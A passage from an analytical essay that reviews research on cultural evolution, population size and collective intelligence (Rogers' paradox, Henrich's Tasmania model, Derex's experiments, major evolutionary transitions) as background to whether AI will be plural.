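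*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage to resources. A group has more senses, more memory and more ways to act than any member, and it can keep information indefinitely by copying it, while an individual's memory lasts a lifetime at most. But the group cannot always use these resources, because the effort of communicating can grow rapidly with group size, members may want different things, and some tasks cannot be divided. Chimpanzees can hunt together, for example, but they cannot easily share the task of cracking a nut.

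### Rogers' paradox

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, showed with a simple model that copying can spread through a population without raising its average fitness. This is surprising because copying can protect individuals from harm. *The evolution of social learning*, a tutorial, gives the example of wild mushrooms, where eating the ones your healthy neighbour eats is safer than testing mushrooms yourself.

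In this model, some people learn for themselves, which is costly but always gives them the right behaviour. Others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. The environment sometimes changes, and then all the old behaviour is wrong. Let *b* be the benefit of the right behaviour, *c* the share of that benefit lost to the cost of individual learning, *u* the chance that the environment changes in a generation, and *p* the proportion of copiers. Individual learners have a fitness of 1 + *b*(1 − *c*). A copier behaves correctly only if the environment has stayed the same and the person they copied was right. If *q* is the chance of this, then

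*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*], which gives *q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)],

and a copier's fitness is 1 + *bq*.

*Does Culture Evolve?* uses the values *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, which give individual learners a constant fitness of 1.1. The first copier has a fitness of 1.2 because everyone else has learned directly from the environment, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy one another and pass on outdated behaviour, which lowers their fitness. Copying stops spreading when copiers make up about 56% of the population, because their fitness has then fallen to 1.1, the same fitness everyone would have if nobody copied.

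The paradox disappears if people check what they copy. Suppose everyone copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and learns individually only if it fails. With the same values, copying succeeds 20% of the time and gives the full benefit of 1. The other 80% of the time, people learn individually and gain 0.1. Average fitness is therefore 1 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 1.28, compared with 1.1 for individual learning alone. Copying now helps everyone because they have to learn for themselves only when it fails.

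The manioc cook could not tell a safe meal from a harmful one, so checking would not have helped her. She needed to copy the right people. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, found one way people can do this without judging who is skilled. Adding age groups to Rogers' model did not resolve the paradox by itself. But when the right behaviour also helped people survive, those who had it were more likely to reach old age, so more of the adults available to copy had it. In one set of simulations, individual learners found the right behaviour only half the time, but with copying the population kept improving until everyone had it.

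Groups can still lose these gains. In the model from *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, the paradox returns once shared knowledge is as accurate as it can get. Copying therefore makes a population more capable only if someone is still testing ideas against the world, or if death and failure remove the bad ones.

### How much individual reasoning does the ratchet need?

*The cognitive niche* (2010), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives individual reasoning a larger role. Pinker argues that humans succeed by working out how the world behaves and using this to get past the defences of plants and animals. Hunters can invent a new trap in an afternoon, but prey need many generations to evolve better defences. He cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. After they had dug several holes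 without success, one man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

The hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. Pinker thinks they also needed cooperation and language, and he argues that know-how, cooperation and language each make the other two more valuable. He disagrees with the cultural account about how much people need to understand to improve their technology.

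In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this in Lille with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be moved in or out. Its speed depended on how far the weights were from the axis and whether they were balanced around it. The students who took part were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. After their attempts, students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

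The wheels got faster along the chain, but the students' understanding of them did not improve. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, when the maximum was about 154. Average understanding scores were 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that mentioned both relevant factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tended to explore only that factor, and they understood it better and the other one worse.

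Osiurak and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Lyon and came to the opposite conclusion, that technical reasoning is important for improving the wheel. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) recount in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that people in Lyon came to understand the wheel better by working with it, even when nobody passed anything on to them. They then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Wheel speed again rose along the chains. Scores on the prediction test had no clear relationship with wheel speed, but people who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

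This is a serious objection to the Lille result, because understanding can improve even when test scores stay flat. But it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Theories and wheels both improved along the Gothenburg chains, partly because people inherited both, so the two would tend to be related even if neither caused the other. In Lille, passing on theories made no difference to speed. However, the Lille students mostly tried sensible arrangements, and Derex and colleagues acknowledged that these good guesses sped up the improvement. The experiments therefore suggest that people can improve a simple device without a correct theory of it, but not that they could do so without any sense of what might work.

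*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which people and learning bots built virtual objects on a computer. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups also made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when members could easily get information from others and the population was large and only partly connected.

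Tradition can preserve a way of doing something, but understanding becomes more important when conditions change, because someone usually has to reason about how to adapt the method. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who follow a recipe without knowing why it works may be stuck if the usual materials run out. Manioc processors with a new variety of root, for instance, would not know which steps they could safely alter.

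### What children can do that apes cannot

If human culture depends on copying, people should be unusually good at it from an early age. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school. If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better on tasks of every kind.

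| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks about the physical world | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Causality tasks | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All tasks about the social world | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that the children did no better than chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, which children then use to acquire most of the other abilities that set human adults apart. Humans gave all the demonstrations, which put the apes at some disadvantage, although the researchers note that earlier studies had found no significant effect from using human demonstrators.

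The tie on causality is less convincing. It depends on a single trial in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children did. On the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a noise where food was hidden, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might be distinctively good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. In that case, the skill that makes people good at learning from one another would also make them good at the kind of reasoning Pinker describes.

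### Did earlier leaps happen without better brains?

The fossil record also counts against Evans and colleagues' claim that earlier leaps in intelligence needed no upgrade to individual brains. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, point out that the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) more than tripled in size over the last few million years. Culture began to accumulate in the same period, but the date is uncertain. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that *Homo erectus* had the social skills needed for cumulative culture one to two million years ago, because its groups left few signs of cultural differences. If they are right, much of the brain growth came before cumulative culture and may have helped make it possible.

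Muthukrishna and colleagues propose that brains and shared knowledge drove each other's growth. Their hypothesis starts from three assumptions:

- Large brains are costly, since they need more energy and are harder to give birth to.
- Large brains can hold more useful knowledge.
- Useful knowledge helps its owner survive or have more offspring.

A larger brain is therefore worth having only if there is enough knowledge to fill it. Individuals can find that knowledge themselves or learn it from others.

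In one simulation, a brain of size *b* holds an amount of knowledge *a*, up to a maximum of *b*. The chance of dying before reproducing is (*b*²/10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*), where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. With λ = 1, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying if the brain is empty and about 9% if it is full. Individual learners acquire knowledge in proportion to their own brain size. Social learners copy someone else's knowledge with some loss, so a child with a bigger brain than its teachers cannot immediately fill it by copying.

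The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals who all learned for themselves, and ran for 200,000 generations. Most simulated species kept relying on individual learning. But under a narrow range of conditions, individuals discovered enough to make copying worthwhile, copying let knowledge accumulate, and the extra knowledge made larger brains a net advantage. Larger brains could hold more knowledge, and groups with more knowledge could support more members, so learners had more people to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture only if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of learning the group's average knowledge alone.

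This happened only when copying was extremely accurate. The threshold was about 85% accuracy if the ancestors were already social learners, but nearly 100% if they were not. Individual learning ability was also essential. When individuals learned poorly on their own, there was little worth copying and brains stayed smaller, but when they learned too well on their own, copying was less likely to spread.

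The simulation shows that this feedback is possible but doesn't show that it happened. Muthukrishna and colleagues also assumed that a brain enlarged for social learning is better at individual learning, so their results are not independent evidence of that link. They compared their simulated species with real ones. Brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 among simulated species that mostly learned socially, compared with 0.42 among those that mostly learned alone. In real primates, the correlation between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is between 0.48 and 0.61.

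That correlation between brain size and group size is also the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which explains large primate brains by the need to keep track of allies, rivals and deceivers. But it does not hold outside primates. Even among primates, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues report, work by DeCasien and colleagues suggests that diet is the main predictor of brain size. Fruit and other rich foods can supply the energy for a big brain, and finding them may also take intelligence.

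The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. Diet and social life might both matter, with a good diet allowing brains to grow and social life making the growth useful. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that knowledge connects the two, since a species that learns to get better food can support larger brains and larger groups. They cite a correlation of 0.69 between brain size and observed social learning in primates, but it fell to 0.36 after researchers allowed for the tendency of closely related species to resemble one another because they share ancestors.

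If diet turns out to be the main cause, the first of Evans and colleagues' "intelligence explosions" was not even mainly social.

### Groups and brains as complements

Evidence from orangutans suggests that learning from others favours individual intelligence rather than replacing it. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested both in zoos, where the animals had similar surroundings. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems by themselves, as one would expect if richer opportunities to learn from others had also favoured better individual learning. This is only modest support, because two species can differ for many other reasons.

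The first premise of the evolutionary argument, that human capability grew through groups and not through better individual brains, is therefore half right. Groups let people accumulate techniques that no individual could have invented, but for most of human evolution people's brains were also getting larger, and probably better. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that culture accounted for more of the growth in capability once brains approached a size that made birth dangerous. People then divided up what they needed to know and spent longer in education. This would explain why technology kept advancing after brains stopped growing, without implying that even larger brains would have been useless.

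Individuals may also gain less from one another once their abilities pass a certain point. In simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, natural selection favoured social learning more strongly among agents of intermediate mental capacity than among those with very little or a great deal. More complex environments increased the advantage of learning from others. We can't use human history to test what happens at the upper end of mental capacity, because everyone who has ever lived has had far more to learn from other people than they could have discovered alone.

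## Do larger populations innovate more?

The second premise of the evolutionary argument is that population size played a large part in the growth of human capability. If people learn most of what they know from others, a larger population should help, because it should contain better experts to copy and more people who might improve on their work. But anthropologists have argued for two decades about whether real societies behave this way.

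### Copying the best

Much of the dispute concerns a model that Henrich devised in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain how a population can lose useful skills. It follows one skill, such as making fishing nets, in a population of *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person because they miss details or misunderstand what they see, but a few end up better through luck or a successful experiment.

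The copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill. The spread, β, is how much learners' results differ. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The tail makes the average result higher than the most common one by εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577.

The change in average skill per generation, Δz, follows in three steps:

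1. If the skills of *N* people follow this curve, the best of them is on average β ln *N* above the mean.
2. Learners who copy the best lose α but regain εβ from the long tail, so on average they end up α − εβ below the person they copied.
3. The change in average skill is the head start from copying the best, minus the loss in copying: Δz = β ln *N* − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*).

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that avoids decline, *N*\* = e^(α/β − ε). This is about 227 people for a skill with α/β = 6 and about 1,674 for a harder skill with α/β = 8. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the necessary population by about 2.7.

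Because the formula contains the logarithm of *N*, every doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β per generation. Going from 500 people to 1,000 helps as much as going from five million to ten million. Variety is as important as numbers, because β, which measures variety, multiplies ln *N*. A population whose members all got the same result would gain nothing from its size, which will matter when the learners are identical copies of an AI model.

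The assumption that everyone copies the best expert is unrealistic, as Henrich acknowledged. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations with other ways of learning. Population size made no difference to skill when people copied only their parents or did whatever most others did. When people copied at random, it made a difference only within a certain range of sizes. Several field studies suggest that hunter-gatherers learn mainly from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues concluded that Henrich's model does not apply to hunter-gatherers.

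Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and later copy others who are clearly better. For instance, Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Henrich's original paper already covered this case. If a share *p* of learners copy the best and the rest copy their parents, the whole right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by *p*, which slows change but leaves the minimum population the same.

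That result holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss. If skills also degrade between parent and child, enough learners must copy the most skilled person to maintain the top skill level without help from the rest. If one learner in ten does so, the threshold rises from 227 to roughly 2,270. So Vaesen and colleagues are right that how people learn affects the result, but Henrich's basic point holds as long as some people seek out experts.

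Other critics question the model's definition of a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, since a tool could also be complex because it has many interdependent parts. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) defined complexity by this interdependence in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, population size mattered much less. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) objects that the model works only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

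Evidence from Tonga makes the model look more realistic. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bell of women learning a weaving technique that was new to them. The women's results did follow a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β implied that the skill could decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after Europeans arrived, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. But European contact changed far more than the number of weavers, so the loss is weak evidence about the effect of population size.

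### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. From that number, Henrich left out children and older adults and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave him an *N* of about 800.

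The archaeological record seemed to show Tasmanians losing technology. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By 3,500 years ago the bone tools had gone. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at about the same time. The Tasmanians whom Europeans later met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. They wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, while their neighbours across the strait had snug possum-skin cloaks. However, the Tasmanians' stone tools had become slightly finer.

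The model can explain why some skills declined while others improved. Suppose isolation cut *N* from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with α/β = 8 would go from gaining 0.87β per generation to losing 0.52β. An easier skill with α/β = 6 would keep improving, but about half as fast. The model also explains why lost skills did not return. Someone might reinvent a good fish trap, but with so few learners the skill would soon degrade again.

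Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, dispute nearly every part of this account. Henrich wrote that the Tasmanians had about 24 items in their toolkit, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had hundreds more. Collard and colleagues traced the larger figure to a rough guess at the combined total for several mainland tribes. Systematic counts of the tools used for getting food exist for five Aboriginal populations:

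| Population | Types of tool | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. That is fair for the number of tool types but less convincing for the number of parts, since the Pitapita had four times as many as the Tasmanians. Only the Tiwi had fewer parts than the Tasmanians. Henrich's theory would predict this, because the Tiwi also lived on islands and had little contact with the mainland.

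The bone tools are a bigger problem for Henrich. Bone points are the only tools that archaeologists are sure the Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were much harder. A shrinking population should lose its hardest skills first, so people who could still make canoes should have been able to make bone points. Perhaps the Tasmanians stopped making bone points because they no longer needed them.

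Henrich and colleagues answer that a tool has to be considered alongside the tools it works with. A bow is useless without a bowstring, so people who forget how to make bowstrings will soon forget how to make arrows too. Some of the bone points were probably used to make warm clothing, and making the clothing may have been the hard skill. This is possible, but clothing rarely survives, so archaeologists mostly have to infer the loss of that skill, whereas they can see the loss of the bone points.

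The claim that Tasmanians stopped eating fish is also doubtful. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, and some historical records suggest that Tasmanians did eat fish. Even if they stopped, they may have had good reason to, since seals and shellfish supplied plenty of protein. The first farmers in Britain also avoided seafood, while their population was growing. Tasmania is therefore more useful as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

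A related model, proposed by Powell, Shennan and Thomas in 2009, has had similar trouble. It uses population density to explain why art, complex tools and other signs of modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places. They estimated past populations from genetic data and found a reasonable match in Africa and the Levant, but a poor one in much of Asia. Collard and colleagues point out that, according to later genetic estimates, the population was unusually low when this behaviour arrived in Europe.

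### Counting tools

Comparing many societies should be more informative than arguing over one. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing tool that ten Pacific island societies used at first contact with Europeans, and the parts in each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

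Islands with larger populations had more types of tool, and the tools had more parts. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 types of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 types. Ridley describes the difference in tool types as sevenfold, but it is closer to five and a half. The relationship between population and tools held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society. Islands in frequent contact with others also tended to have more tools than expected for their population.

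Larger populations tended to have more types of tool, but the number rose slowly with population. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula, which is about eight doublings, and each doubling came with roughly seven more types of tool on average. The Trobriand Islands were one exception. They had 8,000 people and 19 types of tool, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people and 22.

Collard, later a leading critic of the population hypothesis, also found support for it among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts among 40 groups. Including the risk of food shortages did not improve the prediction.

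Hunter-gatherers gave a different result. Collard and colleagues list six studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation, and none of them supported it:

| Evidence | What the study found |
|---|---|
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide | Toolkits varied with the risk of food shortages |
| The same groups, with extra measures | Toolkits varied with risk and mobility |
| 85 groups in western North America | Technology varied with environmental risk |
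| 49 groups from several continents | A link with population vanished after allowing for risk and mobility |
| Stone points in Texas over more than 12,000 years | Variety followed global temperature |
| Fishing in California about 950 to 700 years ago | People switched to new hooks too quickly for a gradual loss of skill |

According to the risk explanation, people who could starve if a hunt fails make specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. Arctic hunters, for example, need a harpoon that works every time, however small their population.

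Henrich and colleagues think these null results mean little. The studies used the number of people in each named group, but the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. Many of the groups in western North America traded with one another, and some used the same shell money. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Testing the theory on such groups is like testing it by counting the kinds of tools in different American cities, which also share knowledge.

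The census figures were also inaccurate. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of them with a careful review of the historical sources, and only one matched. The main dataset gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people, while the review gave them 3,900. Errors of this size would hide most real relationships. They also biased the comparison in favour of environmental risk, because researchers can measure a region's climate far more accurately than its past population.

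Collard and colleagues reply that researchers estimated the farmers' populations in much the same way and still found an effect. Henrich and colleagues dispute this, since the farming data came from other sources and included larger and more isolated societies. Collard and colleagues also argue that better population figures would weaken the theory further. Hunter-gatherers have more complex tools where food is scarce, but fewer people live in such places. This is a good objection to population size as the main cause, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, because harsh conditions could push people to make better tools while low numbers held them back.

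The weakness in Henrich's defence is that nobody has measured the population that shares knowledge for most of these groups. If the theory applies only to that population, census data cannot refute it and can do little to confirm it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, a 2023 paper, notes that the hypothesis may have more predictive power in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers. But farming societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who makes everything the household needs, so larger societies might have better tools because they can support blacksmiths, even if Henrich's mechanism plays no part. This would still count as a benefit of size for the wider question of whether numbers help.

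### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown populations, because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues placed 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net on a computer. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Over repeated rounds, students could see what others in their group had made and how well it had worked. Larger groups were more likely to keep and improve both skills, while small groups often lost the ability to make the net.

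In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Such comparisons are difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as a group doing well. Suppose each player has a 20% chance of retaining the skill of making the net, regardless of what anyone else does. A pair then has a 36% chance that at least one member retains it, and a group of 16 has a 97% chance. The large group would preserve the skill far more reliably even though its members were no better at learning. That may be enough for a society, which can survive with a few good net-makers, but it is not evidence that people learn more in larger groups.

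Two studies from 2014 used chains, in which each generation of participants learned from the one before. Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in ten four-generation chains, with either one or three people per generation. Only the chains with three people per generation improved. Muthukrishna and three colleagues gave each learner either one or five people to copy, called models. Over ten generations, learners with five models got steadily better at an image-editing task, while those with one model did not improve. In a second task, which began with people trained to tie difficult knots, both kinds of chain lost skill, but the one-model chains lost it faster. By the last generation of both tasks, everyone with five models did better than everyone with one.

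Other experiments found no benefit. In 2010, Caldwell and Millen found no link between group size and skill. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, which fits the model, since one competent person is enough to pass on an easy skill. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later study using paper aeroplanes, is harder to dismiss. Participants could see planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those with more people to copy had a wider variety of planes to choose from, including better ones, as the theory predicts. But flight distances improved only when participants had one person to copy.

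An exploratory analysis suggested that participants couldn't keep several designs in mind at once, so they copied less selectively. Those with no one to copy improved about as much as those who had one person to copy. In this task, participants seem to have improved mostly through trial and error, and extra designs hindered them.

Henrich's formula leaves out the effort of finding the best expert. In real life, learners have to compare people, which takes more effort as the population grows. Learners also need to see how a thing was made. In a 2015 experiment by Derex and Boyd, players who could see the full recipe for an object easily reproduced it, while others had to guess the missing ingredients.

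### Why less contact can help

Learners may benefit from having more people to copy. In 2016 Derex and Boyd tested whether it is therefore best for everyone to be able to learn from everyone else, using a game in which players combined ingredients to make medicines. Players could improve their medicines along more than one path, and the best medicines combined products from different paths.

In fully connected groups, everyone could see the most successful player's medicine at once and copied it, so the whole group was soon working on the same path. In partly connected groups of the same size, players could learn from only some of the others at any time, so different parts of the group followed different paths. When those parts later made contact, they could learn something new from one another. Some of these groups made complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

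Copying the best was the source of progress in Henrich's model, but here it also destroyed the variety. The two results are consistent if skill has a single scale in the first case and several possible directions in the second. A group that wants a straighter arrow does well to copy its best arrow-maker immediately. But if the best weapon would combine an arrow with a poison, the group needs someone to have worked on poisons while the others worked on arrows.

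*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, describes modelling work suggesting that an intermediate amount of contact is best for innovation, because too much reduces variety and too little prevents people from combining what they know. Hunter-gatherer life may have provided this balance without anyone planning it. The review describes how people live in separate camps with occasional exchange between them. The BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knows all of them.

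The right amount of contact also depends on whether a society needs many skills or a few excellent ones. In simulations from *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more skills, while denser contact made people better at fewer skills. Skill levels jumped once each person had about five connections on average, because enough people were then working on the same skills.

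Combining inventions could also produce gains that grow much faster than logarithmically with population size. In the society modelled in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate populations invent things and migrants bring the inventions together. Because so many combinations are possible, a small change in population has a disproportionate effect on how much the society knows. Whether real societies benefit this much depends on how many combinations are useful and whether anyone has time to try them.

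There is also a limit to how much people can learn. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models a society in which each generation must master existing knowledge before adding to it. As knowledge grows, learning takes up more of people's time and resources until nothing is left for new work, and progress stops. Better ways of choosing whom to copy raise this limit but do not remove it.

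### From islands to the world economy

Some economists have gone much further than Henrich. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people would produce twice as many inventions, so technology's growth rate would be proportional to population. For most of history, better technology led to more food and therefore more people, so the population's growth rate should have risen in proportion to its size.

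This prediction is striking because when populations reproduce at a steady rate, their growth rate does not rise as they get larger. The prediction matches estimates of world population fairly well from prehistory until the 1960s, when growth began to slow as richer families had fewer children. But the estimates for early periods are very rough, and other things also improved as the population grew, including writing, trade and government.

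Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. The theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

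Henrich and colleagues cite research in which the logarithm of a city's population strongly predicted how many patents and inventors it had. Inventive people also move to large cities, which may explain some of this correlation.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, provides the best modern evidence on how much research new ideas require. It measures research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which it estimates from research spending and wages. If Kremer's simplest assumption were right, research productivity would stay constant, and more researchers would mean proportionally faster progress.

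Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had not sped up. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

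Without the extra researchers, progress in chips would probably have slowed down long ago. These results show that a growing population of researchers can be necessary just to maintain a steady pace. The easier discoveries may come first, more people may duplicate one another's work, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.

In Henrich's formula, making *N* 18 times larger adds 2.9β to the gain in each generation, so progress would stay level if copying losses, α, grew by the same amount. The comparison is loose, because α doesn't measure how hard new ideas are to find. Still, in both cases large increases in numbers bring modest returns.

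In the formula, reducing the copying loss by 6.9β would help as much as making the population a thousand times larger. Better teaching, writing things down or more capable learners could achieve this. Population size probably did contribute to human progress, especially where people were in contact and had different things to offer. But the second premise cannot treat size as enough by itself, since a small population that learns well can outperform a much larger one that learns badly.

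## Has evolution also merged many individuals into one?

People in a large, well-connected population may share most of what they know, but they still have separate children and separate aims. Other organisms have combined so completely that their descendants can no longer live apart. The cells in a human body, for example, descend from cells that once lived alone. Evans and colleagues cite such changes as a reason to expect AI to be plural, but in each change many individuals became a single larger one.

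### From separate cells to animals

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that a few such changes shaped the history of life. In *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), they saw no theoretical reason for lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. Animals are nevertheless more complex than single-celled organisms, and the two biologists suggested that this complexity arose through a series of major transitions in how organisms store and pass on information.

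In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) consider only transitions that produced a new kind of individual, leaving out others such as the origin of language. In *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, Clarke (2014) describes these transitions as changes in the level at which natural selection acts.

| Before | After | What the parts can no longer do |
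|---|---|---|
| Separate replicating molecules | Genes joined in a genome | Copy themselves without the rest of the cell |
| Two kinds of simple cell | A complex cell with mitochondria, which supply its energy | Reproduce apart (mitochondria) |
| Single cells | Animals, plants and fungi | Live and reproduce alone |
| Solitary insects | Colonies, as in some termites | Raise young without workers (queens) or have any (workers) |

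West and colleagues set two conditions for a completed transition. The parts must depend on one another so heavily that they can reproduce only as part of the whole, and the group must have so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as a single organism. Some groups meet only one condition. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without workers or soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, but 5–14% of them compete to become queens, which wastes labour.

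Mutual dependence usually grows out of division of labour. Specialising helps when a task becomes more efficient the more effort goes into it. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproducing, and a cell's output on each task is the square of the effort it puts in. If both cells split their effort evenly, their combined output is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 on each task. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, the output is 1 on each task. With diminishing returns, such as output equal to the square root of effort, two generalists would do better, producing about 1.41 on each task.

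But a cell that only swims leaves no descendants. Selection can favour this if the cell that reproduces carries the same genes, and biologists express the condition with a version of Hamilton's rule. Helping pays when

*r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*,

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the helper enables another to raise, *C* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₒ are its relatedness to each.

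If a worker's parents mate only with each other, it shares half its genes with its siblings and half with its own young. The two values of *r* cancel out, so selection favours helping whenever it produces more offspring in total. If the mother mates with many males, most siblings share only a quarter of their genes. A worker that gave up two offspring to add three siblings would then pass on fewer genes, since 3 × ¼ is less than 2 × ½. The colony would still gain a member, so its interests conflict with the worker's. In a group of clones, both values are 1 and this conflict disappears.

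The evidence fits this reasoning well. According to West and colleagues, organisms that can live only as multicellular groups have evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing, which makes the group clonal. Slime moulds, which form groups when separate cells come together, have never evolved beyond part-time multicellular life. Insect colonies with permanent workers evolved only from species with lifelong monogamy or asexual reproduction. Greater benefits from cooperation cannot simply make up for lower relatedness, because members of even a very productive group can have different interests.

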